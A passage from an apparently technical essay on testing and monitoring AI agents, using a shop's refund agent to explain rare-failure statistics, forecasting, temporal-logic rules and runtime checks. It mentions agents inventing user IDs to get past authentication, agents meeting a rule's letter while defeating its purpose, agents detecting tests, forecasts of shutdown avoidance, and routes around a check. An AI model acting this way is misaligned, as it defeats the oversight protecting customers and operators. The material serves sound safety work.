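Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also give the wrong answer when the stages share a cause. Suppose something about one conversation in 100 makes the agent gullible throughout. Tests of single stages would show a 1% success rate at each, and multiplying two stages would give 1 in 10,000. The real chance of passing both is 1 in 100, because the same conversations pass both stages. This danger is hard to dismiss because every step of an agent's run depends on the same growing text. The figures of 169 and 10 come from test results published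 in 2024 for two models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present them as conditional on their model of the task.

### How long it takes to show a very low rate

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software for uses such as flight control, which might be required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would have to wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would have to wait 114 years.

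Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the bugs found in one experimental program. The curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds frequent faults first, and there can be many rare ones. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use.

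Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. The expected testing time is approximately

D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in use, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the acceptable probability of failure. With a test time of a tenth of a second and the same target of 10⁻⁹, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input once a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days.

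Simulation can partly speed up the testing of agents. A simulated customer answers a question in a second, while a real one may take ten minutes, and the shop can run many copies of the simulation at once. If a simulated run takes two minutes, 300,000 runs take 10,000 hours, or just over four days on 100 copies. If none of those runs had a violation, the upper bound would be one violation a month.

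But the shop's agent handles 100,000 customers a month, so for a 99.9% chance of a month with no violations, its violation rate has to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing that would take 300 million clean runs, or more than 11 years on the same 100 copies, and the shop would have replaced the model many times by then. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* about benchmarks on which models score almost 100%. A model that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 99.999% of the time are hard to tell apart on these benchmarks, but the shop would see 100 failures a month with the first and one with the second.

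Butler and Finelli note that, besides running the tests, the tester must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs three minutes to read a trace, 300,000 traces take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A program can check simple properties, such as whether an identity check came before the refund, almost instantly, but the resulting bound applies only to those properties.

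### When a clean result is informative

An upper bound is always available, but it may be too high to be of use. Kaur therefore asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester is deciding between two possibilities: the agent has a worrying violation rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur mostly sets at half of p. A clean result on n tests multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

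[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With p at 1% and 520 tests, this is about 0.07. A tester who started with even odds would now consider the acceptable rate almost 14 times as likely as the worrying one. With p at 0.1% the multiplier is 0.77, which hardly changes anything. The number of clean tests needed rises in proportion as the worrying rate falls:

| Worrying rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | Clean tests to divide the odds by ten |
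|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The change in odds a tester should require depends on the stakes. Kaur calculates that a tester who starts with even odds should require a hundredfold change if releasing a bad agent would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. That takes 915 clean tests at a failure rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

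Kaur then supposes a limit of 100,000 independent tests. Even if the agent passes them all, the result cannot halve the odds when the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For the shop, a violation that happens ten times a month is above this boundary, and one that happens once a month is just below it. The boundary is not very sensitive to Kaur's choices. By the same formula, comparing the worrying rate with a perfect agent instead of a half-as-bad one would only lower it by a factor of two. Running ten times as many tests could lower it by a factor of ten.

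Above the boundary, Kaur defends ordinary benchmarks against critics who consider them worthless. In a set of 520 tests, a result with no failures can even be stronger evidence than a failure. If the possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the tester expects about five failures or about three, so a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. For worrying rates below about 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts has an 81% chance of passing it without a failure.

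When a failure is too rare to measure by testing, it can help to count a broader class of events that includes it. The shop may never see a refund go to a thief during testing, but it could count every time the agent tries to call the refund tool before the identity check, including harmless attempts. These attempts are more frequent, and an upper bound on their rate is also an upper bound on the rate of thefts that begin with a skipped check.

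A few well-designed tests can provide more evidence than many passive ones. Suppose a skilled tester spends an afternoon trying to talk the agent into refunding someone else's order. Let q₁ be her chance of success against an unsafe agent and q₀ her chance against an acceptable one. If she fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe change by a factor of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall to 1/9 of their previous value. The shop would need about 4,400 clean runs of passive tests at a rate of 1 in 1,000 to reduce the odds by the same factor.

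A tester's failure to break an agent is evidence that the agent is acceptable only if she succeeds more often against unsafe agents than against acceptable ones. If she succeeds against 90% of both, her failure provides no evidence. If the rates are 90% for unsafe agents and 85% for acceptable ones, five failed campaigns by independent testers provide less evidence than one failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. Reports of such testing often give only an attack success rate, which does not show how well the test separates unsafe agents from acceptable ones.

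Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the mathematics, and real ones are hard to get. The shop could estimate q₁ by having the tester attack a copy of the agent without the identity rule. To estimate q₀, it would need an agent it already knows is acceptable. The tester's whole afternoon counts as one test, even if she sends 100 messages, because she adapts each message to the last reply. If the real agent detects the test and the weakened copy does not, the estimate of q₁ will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

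### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A passed test can also show how close the system came to failing. An agent might answer two customers correctly, although it would get the first answer wrong once in 1,000 attempts and the second once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability, meaning the probability that the model's response to the query shows a specified behaviour. The paper's method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set to the higher ones that a larger number of queries would include.

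First, the researchers convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p but spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores. For each one, they estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line through the ten points:

ln S = aψ + b.

The choice of a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which this line is approximately straight.

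To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(In their paper, this equation has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) The last step converts the score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. The calculation is easier with the exponents, which shrink by the same factor on such a line each time n grows tenfold. Here the factor is 6/4 = 1.5. The next exponent is 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67, so one query in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.002. The one after that is 2.67/1.5 ≈ 1.78, which gives about 0.017 for one query in 100,000. A set of 1,000 tests would probably have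 contained no failures, yet the forecast is that about one customer a month will have a problem that the agent gets wrong at least 1.7% of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions to make it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test set sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

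The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most of these experiments tested for one fixed harmful sentence, because its probability can be calculated in a single pass through the model. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

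Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they only asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two written options. They caution that a model's answers may not match what it does in more open situations. This matters for agents because GLM-5.2 was much better at judging proposed actions than at carrying out the same tasks.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses what happens when a test set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one customer in 5,000 writes on behalf of someone who has died. A set of 1,000 test cases has an 82% chance of including no such customer, although the shop hears from about 20 a month. A line fitted to the other cases can't predict how the agent will treat these customers. Forecasts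 are also too low if the trend bends upwards beyond the tested range, but chance errors in the ten highest scores tend to make forecasts slightly too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. These results cover only one behaviour and one set of prompts, but they are a good reason not to treat the 34% as typical.

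They also applied the method to an agent, a small neural network that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. They believe this is the first such use outside language models. They included so few layouts with traps that most test sets contained none, then trained the network so that its worst result could be forecast more accurately. The squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of 14, and the worst result also improved. However, making forecasts more accurate does not guarantee safety. In an experiment with a language model that had to keep a password secret, training without a safeguard made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%.

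Neither pair of experiments involved an agent that calls tools. The shop could try the method at a single decision, such as the moment after an identity check has failed. If the supplier reveals the probabilities the model gives each possible next word, the shop can use them to work out how likely the agent is to call the refund tool. This is much harder if the model reasons at length first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which differs each time. For a whole run, the shop would have to repeat each case many times, and 500 repeats are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million. It should also check how much the forecast changes when it fits the line to the top 20 scores instead of the top ten. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes similar stability checks for a related kind of extreme-value fit.

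Testers can use importance sampling to measure rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. The tester changes the model so that it fails more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each result. Suppose the modified agent skips the identity check in one run out of five, and each of those runs is 100,000 times as likely from the modified agent as from the original. Each then counts as 1/100,000 of a violation, so the estimated rate for the original agent is 0.2/100,000, or 2 in a million. Seeing a few such violations with the original agent would take millions of runs.

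*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where they could best check the answers, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

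Yang and colleagues used two very small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, and estimated probabilities for one fixed input at a time. Their method also requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a shop that rents its model from a supplier doesn't have access to them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, without the weights, how often prompts from a defined distribution cause a severe behaviour.

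Importance sampling also becomes harder as runs get longer. A trace's weight is the product of one ratio for each word the model wrote, so small differences in the ratios multiply into enormous differences in weight. If each trace is a 30-step conversation with a customer, a handful of traces could determine almost the whole estimate.

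## Writing down what an agent may and must do

A tester can count violations only after someone has decided what a violation is. The shop's specification has to settle this for runs that nobody has seen yet, so it states properties, as in property-based testing, rather than listing good and bad traces. Every trace the agent could produce either satisfies or violates the rule "no refund before a successful identity check", even if the rule's author never foresaw the broken kettle.

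One short rule can cover a very large number of traces. A rule that forbids refunds without an earlier identity check excludes about half of the 30-call sequences the agent could make with its 12 tools. This is roughly 10³² sequences, and the rule excludes them without listing any.

### Limits on single actions

The simplest rule is a permission. The shop lists the tools the agent may call and forbids all others, so a program can check a call by the tool's name alone.

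A limit on arguments takes more information. To check that a refund is no larger than the order, the program needs the price, which it has to take from an earlier lookup or from the database. Even then, two refunds of $40 on a $60 order would each pass. The rule should cover the running total:

earlier refunds on the order + this refund ≤ price paid.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that handles such rules by keeping counters during a run. Its basic tests check, for example, whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or whether a number is within a limit. Each test has a definite yes-or-no answer, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

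### Rules about order

Xiao and colleagues use linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) for rules that span several actions. Engineers have long used temporal logic to check hardware and software, and the finite version suits agents because their runs end.

A formula starts from facts that are true or false at each action in the trace. Let "refund" be true when the action is a refund call, and "verified" when it is an identity check that returned a match. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Four more operators deal with time, where φ and ψ stand for any smaller formulas:

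| Formula | When it is true at a given action |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | There is a next action, and φ is true there |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later action |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later action |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or at some later action, and φ is true at every action from now until just before it |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first action. The shop's ordering rule is

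(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund.

The left half requires a successful identity check with no refund before it. The right half allows runs with no refund at all. Without the right half, a run in which a customer only asked when her parcel would arrive would violate the rule, because "until" requires the identity check to happen at some point.

In the first kettle run, the agent sends a message and then makes a successful identity check, so the left half is true. In the second, it looks up the order, issues the refund and confirms it, so both halves are false and the run breaks the rule.

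A program can check this rule with three states: "waiting", "cleared" and "broken". It starts in "waiting". A successful check moves it to "cleared" and a refund moves it to "broken", and it never leaves either state. Other actions leave the state unchanged. A run satisfies the rule unless it ends in "broken". Every LTLf formula has an equivalent machine of this kind, called a deterministic finite automaton.

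The formula still lets a customer prove who she is and then get a refund on someone else's order, because one successful check satisfies it for the whole run. The shop needs a second rule, G(refund → same_account), where "same_account" means the order belongs to the account the agent verified.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 paper on temporal assertions, tried rules of this kind on a demonstration system from Google with three agents, which handle weather questions, greetings and farewells. The first assertion was that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the greeting and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. The second applied the same rule to the farewell agent. The third was that once the weather agent regains control, the next call must fetch the weather or hand over to one of the other two agents.

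Ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet running all three agents produced no failures. In another ten runs, with a small Llama 3.2 model running the greeting and farewell agents, the assertions flagged occasional mistakes. The trial was small and used one two-line script, and ten clean runs leave a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. The paper is more useful on how much to specify. It includes a complete diagram of the system's permitted states, but argues that enforcing such a diagram often over-specifies a system. Short assertions can enforce the order that matters and leave the rest to the agent.

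### Contracts on tools

The shop can also attach rules to a tool. A precondition must hold before the agent calls it, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. For a refund of amount a on an order with an unrefunded balance b, the contract might be:

- **Before:** the customer is verified and owns the order, and 0 < a ≤ b.
- **After:** the balance is b − a, the payment system shows a refund of a, and no other order has changed.

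Planning software has long described actions this way. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, give the standard form. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true, and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. The action changes the state to

(s − deleted facts) ∪ added facts.

Suppose a full refund requires the facts "verified" and "paid", and replaces "paid" with "refunded". A second refund of the same order then fails its precondition because "paid" is no longer true, even without a rule against double refunds.

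A failed precondition usually means the agent called the tool when it shouldn't have. A failed postcondition may mean the tool reported success even though the payment failed, in which case the agent is about to tell the customer something false.

Xiao and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way for whole runs. Each of their contracts has an assumption A about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee G about its conduct, and a trace meets the contract if A → G. If the assumption is that the identity tool gives a valid answer and the tool returns nonsense, the trace meets the contract whatever the agent does next. The shop may still have lost money, so it should treat failed assumptions as incidents too.

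### Safety and liveness

Rules that only forbid things don't make an agent useful, so a specification also needs duties, such as telling the customer about every refund:

G(refund → F confirmation).

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that something bad must never happen. More exactly, every trace that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no continuation could repair it. A liveness property is a rule that something good must eventually happen. Whatever the agent has done so far, some continuation would still satisfy it.

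| Rule for the shop's agent | Kind | When a breach becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Call only permitted tools | Safety | At the forbidden call |
| Never refund more than the customer paid | Safety | At the refund that exceeds the price |
| No refund before a successful identity check | Safety | At the early refund |
| Meet each tool's preconditions | Safety | At the call |
| Confirm every refund before the run ends | Liveness | At the end of the run |
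| Confirm every refund in the very next action | Part of each | At the next action, or at the end if the run stops there |

A program can block an early refund before it takes effect, but when an agent neglects a duty, there is no single action to block. An agent that has issued a refund without sending a confirmation violates its duty only if the run ends before it sends one. The shop therefore has to define when a run ends. For example, it should specify whether the agent still owes the customer an email if she closes the chat window as soon as she sees the refund.

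### What is hard to express as a formula

Formulas can only check facts that a program can read from the trace. A program can search a message for rude words, but a breezy reply to a widow returning her late husband's coat might not contain any. A refund cap doesn't stop the agent from refunding the full $60 price of a kettle because its lid is scratched. And a customer may ask to cancel her kettle order so that she can buy the same one in tomorrow's sale, unaware that it has sold out. A good shop assistant would warn her before cancelling, but an agent that cancels immediately has still followed her instructions.

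Formal rules can also miss parts of a written procedure. Xiao and colleagues turned the policies of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, into 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depended on facts in the database.

A formula also treats a breach of form the same as a serious one. All three τ²-bench policies forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both in the same turn in 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful runs. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of tasks that it completed four times out of four without breaking any rule. The share was 0% in all three service areas, but 59%, 26% and 19% when that one rule was left out. The shop should therefore record how serious each breach is.

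### Specifications in ordinary language

AI developers mostly specify good behaviour in prose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that combines general principles with specific rules. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an older method, trains a model on a list of written principles. As Dantas and colleagues point out, such a list has no formal semantics, so two principles may conflict and nobody can prove that a model complies with either.

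In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two, such as a request for a punchy claim that moving to the cloud will certainly halve a company's IT costs. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

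The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using three models from different companies as judges. In a random sample of the requests, the judges flagged all five models' answers for 1.1% of requests. For requests where the five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. If five quite different answers all fail, the fault may lie in the specification. Some cases support this. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also restrict dangerous information, so for some research questions both helping and refusing break a principle.

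The judges had trouble with the text as well. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa across all the judges was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked the model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge approved, citing a principle that lets the model push back like a conscientious employee. Another objected because the Model Spec allows users to ask the model to transform their own text.

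These rates don't show how often ordinary users run into a conflict, because the researchers designed the requests to cause one. Comparing models also fails to reveal errors that they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues think the Model Spec required them to write it. The shop could still afford to use the method to find unclear wording in its refund policy. It could give the policy and 50 awkward cases to several models, then rewrite the passages on which they disagree.

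### Translating prose into logic

If the shop's policy is a page of prose, someone has to turn parts of it into formulas. Language models can help, but a formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations kept the original meaning. The benchmark, Planetarium (July 2024), tests how well models translate descriptions of small planning problems into PDDL, a language that planning software reads. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. The software could parse 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and solve 94.4% of them, so most of the errors could be found only by checking the meaning.

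For that check, Zuo and colleagues turned each translation and its reference answer into graphs of objects and facts, filled in the goal facts that the text left implicit, and tested whether the graphs matched. Many translations failed because they added object types that these problems didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored those additions. The benchmark covers only three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting tiles.

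Newer models have largely solved these problems. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems and allowed each model up to two repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the meaning every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 93% of cases, or 98% when it saw a worked example first. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so in 27% of cases without the example and 42% with it.

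Results were much less clear for problems with quantities or durations, which the shop's rules also contain. The automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the final translations by the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. A correct translation can differ from the reference, so the true share of correct translations is unknown.

Planetarium's texts describe tasks, whereas the shop needs to translate rules. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and collected five formulas per requirement from each model, 450 in all. They judged the formulas by hand and found that between 63% and 83% were right at the first attempt, depending on the model, with GPT-5.2 doing best.

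The most common error was to leave out part of the requirement. For example, one sentence allowed the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. Only 27% of the formulas for this sentence were correct, and many covered just one of the two roles.

Another requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were right. Simplified, a typical wrong answer was

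G(no exception applies → override is allowed).

When an exception applies, the "if" part is false, so the whole implication is true whatever happens next. The formula therefore never forbids an override. A model could make the same mistake with the shop's policy that "verified customers can get refunds" by writing it as "if verified, then a refund is allowed", which doesn't forbid refunds to unverified customers. The formula "if refund, then verified" does forbid them.

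Fifteen requirements are too few to rank models, and success depends heavily on the sentences being translated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports about 95% exact matches on short, regular academic sentences and treats complex industrial requirements as the harder case. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small models with added help. The help raised Mistral-7B's share of grammatically valid formulas from 10% to 93%, but no version got more than 40% of the meanings right.

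### When a rule is missing

Even a perfectly translated policy may not cover the case at hand. Xiao and colleagues ran their rules over 5,435 recorded runs in which customer-service agents had done something their procedures forbade. The rules caught 75.1% of them. Giving the program perfect knowledge of the most influential fact raised this to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules.

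The usual remedy is to forbid by default. If the shop adds a voucher tool, the agent can't use it until someone writes a rule allowing it. The shop can also check how each tool's preconditions might fail, and write a new rule after every incident. Default bans work for tools and amounts but not for conversation, because nobody can list every permitted sentence. For messages, the shop needs a general instruction, such as passing unfamiliar requests to a person, and some way to notice unusual behaviour that no rule covers.

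### When a rule is wrong

A wrong rule can be more dangerous than a missing one because the check runs and reports no violation. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original. This helps readers who don't know temporal logic, but if a model does the back-translation, it may hide the error the reader is looking for. Using a model as the reviewer is also risky. In a check of 24 translations by Rosa and colleagues, a model acting as critic agreed with human judgement on only 13. It accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

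A better test is to run the formula on traces whose verdict is already known. The first kettle run should pass, the second should fail, and a run in which the customer only asks about delivery should pass. The shop can also get two independent translations of the same sentence. Because each formula has an automaton, a program can find any trace that one accepts and the other rejects, and show it to whoever wrote the policy. That person can decide whether the run was acceptable without knowing how to read logic.

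Two rules can each be sensible and still conflict. Suppose the shop requires a refund for every customer who reports a broken item, and no refund before an identity check. A program that looks for any trace satisfying both rules will easily find one, such as a run in which no one reports a broken item. The conflict appears only when the shop adds a situation in which a customer reports a broken kettle and never passes the check. No trace then satisfies both rules. ContrAgent searches for conflicts among rules together with their assumptions, so it needs someone to have written such situations down. The shop could resolve this conflict by letting the agent hand the customer to a person.

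### When an agent follows only the letter of a rule

One of Xiao and colleagues' example formulas allows a refund only after the agent calls a policy-checking tool. The agent can satisfy this formula even if it issues a refund that the tool has refused. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which agents got past authentication checks by inventing user IDs. Rules written in prose can also let poor responses pass. Zhang and colleagues tested models with a request from a user in a dangerous area who wanted to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, and the judges found every answer compliant, although some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself and others only refused.

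Part of the remedy is to write rules about results. For example, "verified" should mean that the identity tool returned a match for the right account, based on details the customer supplied. Each prohibition should also have a matching duty, so that refusing everything doesn't count as good behaviour.

If no formula captures a rule's purpose, the shop can write the purpose next to the rule and ask a person or a model to judge whether runs serve it. If the rule is "Confirm every refund, so that the customer knows how much she will get and when," a reviewer can fail a message that reads "Done." Reviewers will sometimes disagree, as Zhang and colleagues' judges did. The shop can also track the outcome the rule was meant to improve. If the agent confirms every refund and just as many customers write in to ask where their money is as before, the rule isn't achieving its purpose.

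## Checking each action before it takes effect

A rule has no effect until a program applies it to the agent's proposed actions. A runtime check does this inside the harness, evaluating one action at a time using the trace so far.

### The steps of a check

1. The harness holds the proposed call instead of carrying it out.
2. The check extracts facts from the trace, from the call's arguments and, if a rule needs it, from the shop's database.
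3. It evaluates every rule that concerns this kind of action, as if the action had already joined the trace.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, alters it or passes it to a person.
5. It logs the proposal, the facts and the verdict, and adds the tool's result if the call went ahead.

In the second kettle run, the agent proposes the $60 refund straight after looking up the order. The check finds that the order cost $60, that the shop has refunded nothing on it so far, and that the trace contains no successful identity check. The refund satisfies the rule about running totals, because 0 + 60 ≤ 60. But it would break the ordering rule, whose automaton would move from "waiting" to "broken", so the check blocks the call.

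The agent receives a message, in place of a tool result, that it must match the customer to the order's account before any refund. It asks for her email address and postcode, the identity tool returns a match, and the agent proposes the same refund again. Every rule is now satisfied, so the payment goes out, and the check confirms that the order's unrefunded balance has fallen to zero.

If the agent had proposed $66, the check could have cut the amount to $60. But the agent may already have promised the customer $66, so blocking the refund and giving a reason is usually safer than silently changing the amount. Escalation suits cases that the rules can't settle, such as a refund request that arrives while the identity tool is down.

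The shop must also decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the call through so that a bug in a check can't stop good work. That is sensible in an experiment, but a shop would do better to hold the refund for a person to review. The check also has to be the only route to the tool. If the agent can run code on a machine that stores the payment system's password, it can move money without proposing a refund call.

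### What a check can guarantee

Checking each action can guarantee that an agent obeys a safety property (a rule that something bad must never happen), which no amount of testing can do. Every breach of such a rule happens at a definite point in the trace. The trace starts empty, with no breach. If the check allows only actions that don't cause one, the rule holds after every step and so for the whole run, whatever actions the model proposes.

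This argument applies to any model and needs no sample of test cases, but it depends on the check running on every action, extracting the facts correctly and finishing before the action takes effect.

Checks of this kind can't enforce duties, such as confirming every refund. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that monitors that watch a run and halt it at a breach can enforce only safety properties. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) cite this result in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* to make the practical point that a monitor can refuse an action but can't force one.

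In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress single actions and insert new ones. In the shop, an edit automaton could send a standard confirmation email whenever the agent doesn't. It could also hold a refund until the agent has written the confirmation, then release both, but this fails if the agent needs the refund's reference number to write the message. Insertion works only for duties the monitor can carry out itself, which excludes resolving a customer's complaint.

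The shop can also treat ending the run as an action and refuse it until the agent has sent any confirmation email it owes. This turns the duty into a prohibition, which a check can enforce, but it doesn't make the agent write the email. A confused agent may use up its 30 steps without doing so, and the harness then has to act without the agent.

Any test of a check must count both the violations the check stops and the good runs it spoils, because a check that blocked every action would satisfy every prohibition.

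### From single calls to whole plans

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, is a language for writing runtime rules. Each rule names a trigger, one or more predicates and a response. For the shop, the trigger could be a refund call, the predicate "the amount exceeds $100", and the response a request for human approval. When the agent attempts a triggering action, AgentSpec tests the predicates and, if they are true, carries out the response.

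Checking an action before it takes effect works well if the action itself shows the violation. It works less well if the decision depends on earlier steps, such as which account the agent verified nine steps ago. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for rules that depend on earlier steps and compares it with three others on 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. The three included Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls, and a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole trace.

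| System | Violations caught, of 72 | Good runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

VIGIL first turns each tool call into a standard record of the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of its output. A language model translates the written specification into rules that use only names and values found in those records. A solver, a program that decides if a set of logical statements can all be true together, then receives the recorded facts and one rule at a time. The run breaks the rule exactly when

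facts ∧ rule

is unsatisfiable, meaning that the statements contradict each other.

For the second kettle run, the facts are that event 1 was a lookup of the order and event 2 is a refund on it. The rule requires each refund to have an earlier successful identity check on the same account. The only earlier event is the lookup, so the requirement is not met and the solver reports a contradiction. It also returns a smallest set of conflicting statements, which identifies event 2 as the call to block.

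VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average. The model's translation took 4.05 seconds of that and the solver 0.27, so a shop that translates its rules once and reuses them would avoid most of the delay. The runs were recorded, so the table shows how well each system detects violations but not what an agent does after it is blocked. On two other test sets, where a single forbidden command usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 97% and 93% of violations and VIGIL caught 99% and 94%, so the shop needs the more complex system only for rules that link several steps.

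Another drawback of checking one call at a time is that the agent may have no permitted way to finish by the time a call is blocked. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks a plan before the agent calls any tool. A model writes the plan as a graph of stages joined by tool calls, with conditions on the branches. Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, tries to show that every call meets its tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys every rule. If a proof fails, the model is told which one and tries again, up to eight times.

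One example plan looked up an airline booking, confirmed that it was less than 24 hours old and cancelled it. The verifier rejected the plan because none of its paths checked whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. The same method can also handle required actions. For example, a shop's plan could fail the proof if any path included a refund but no confirmation.

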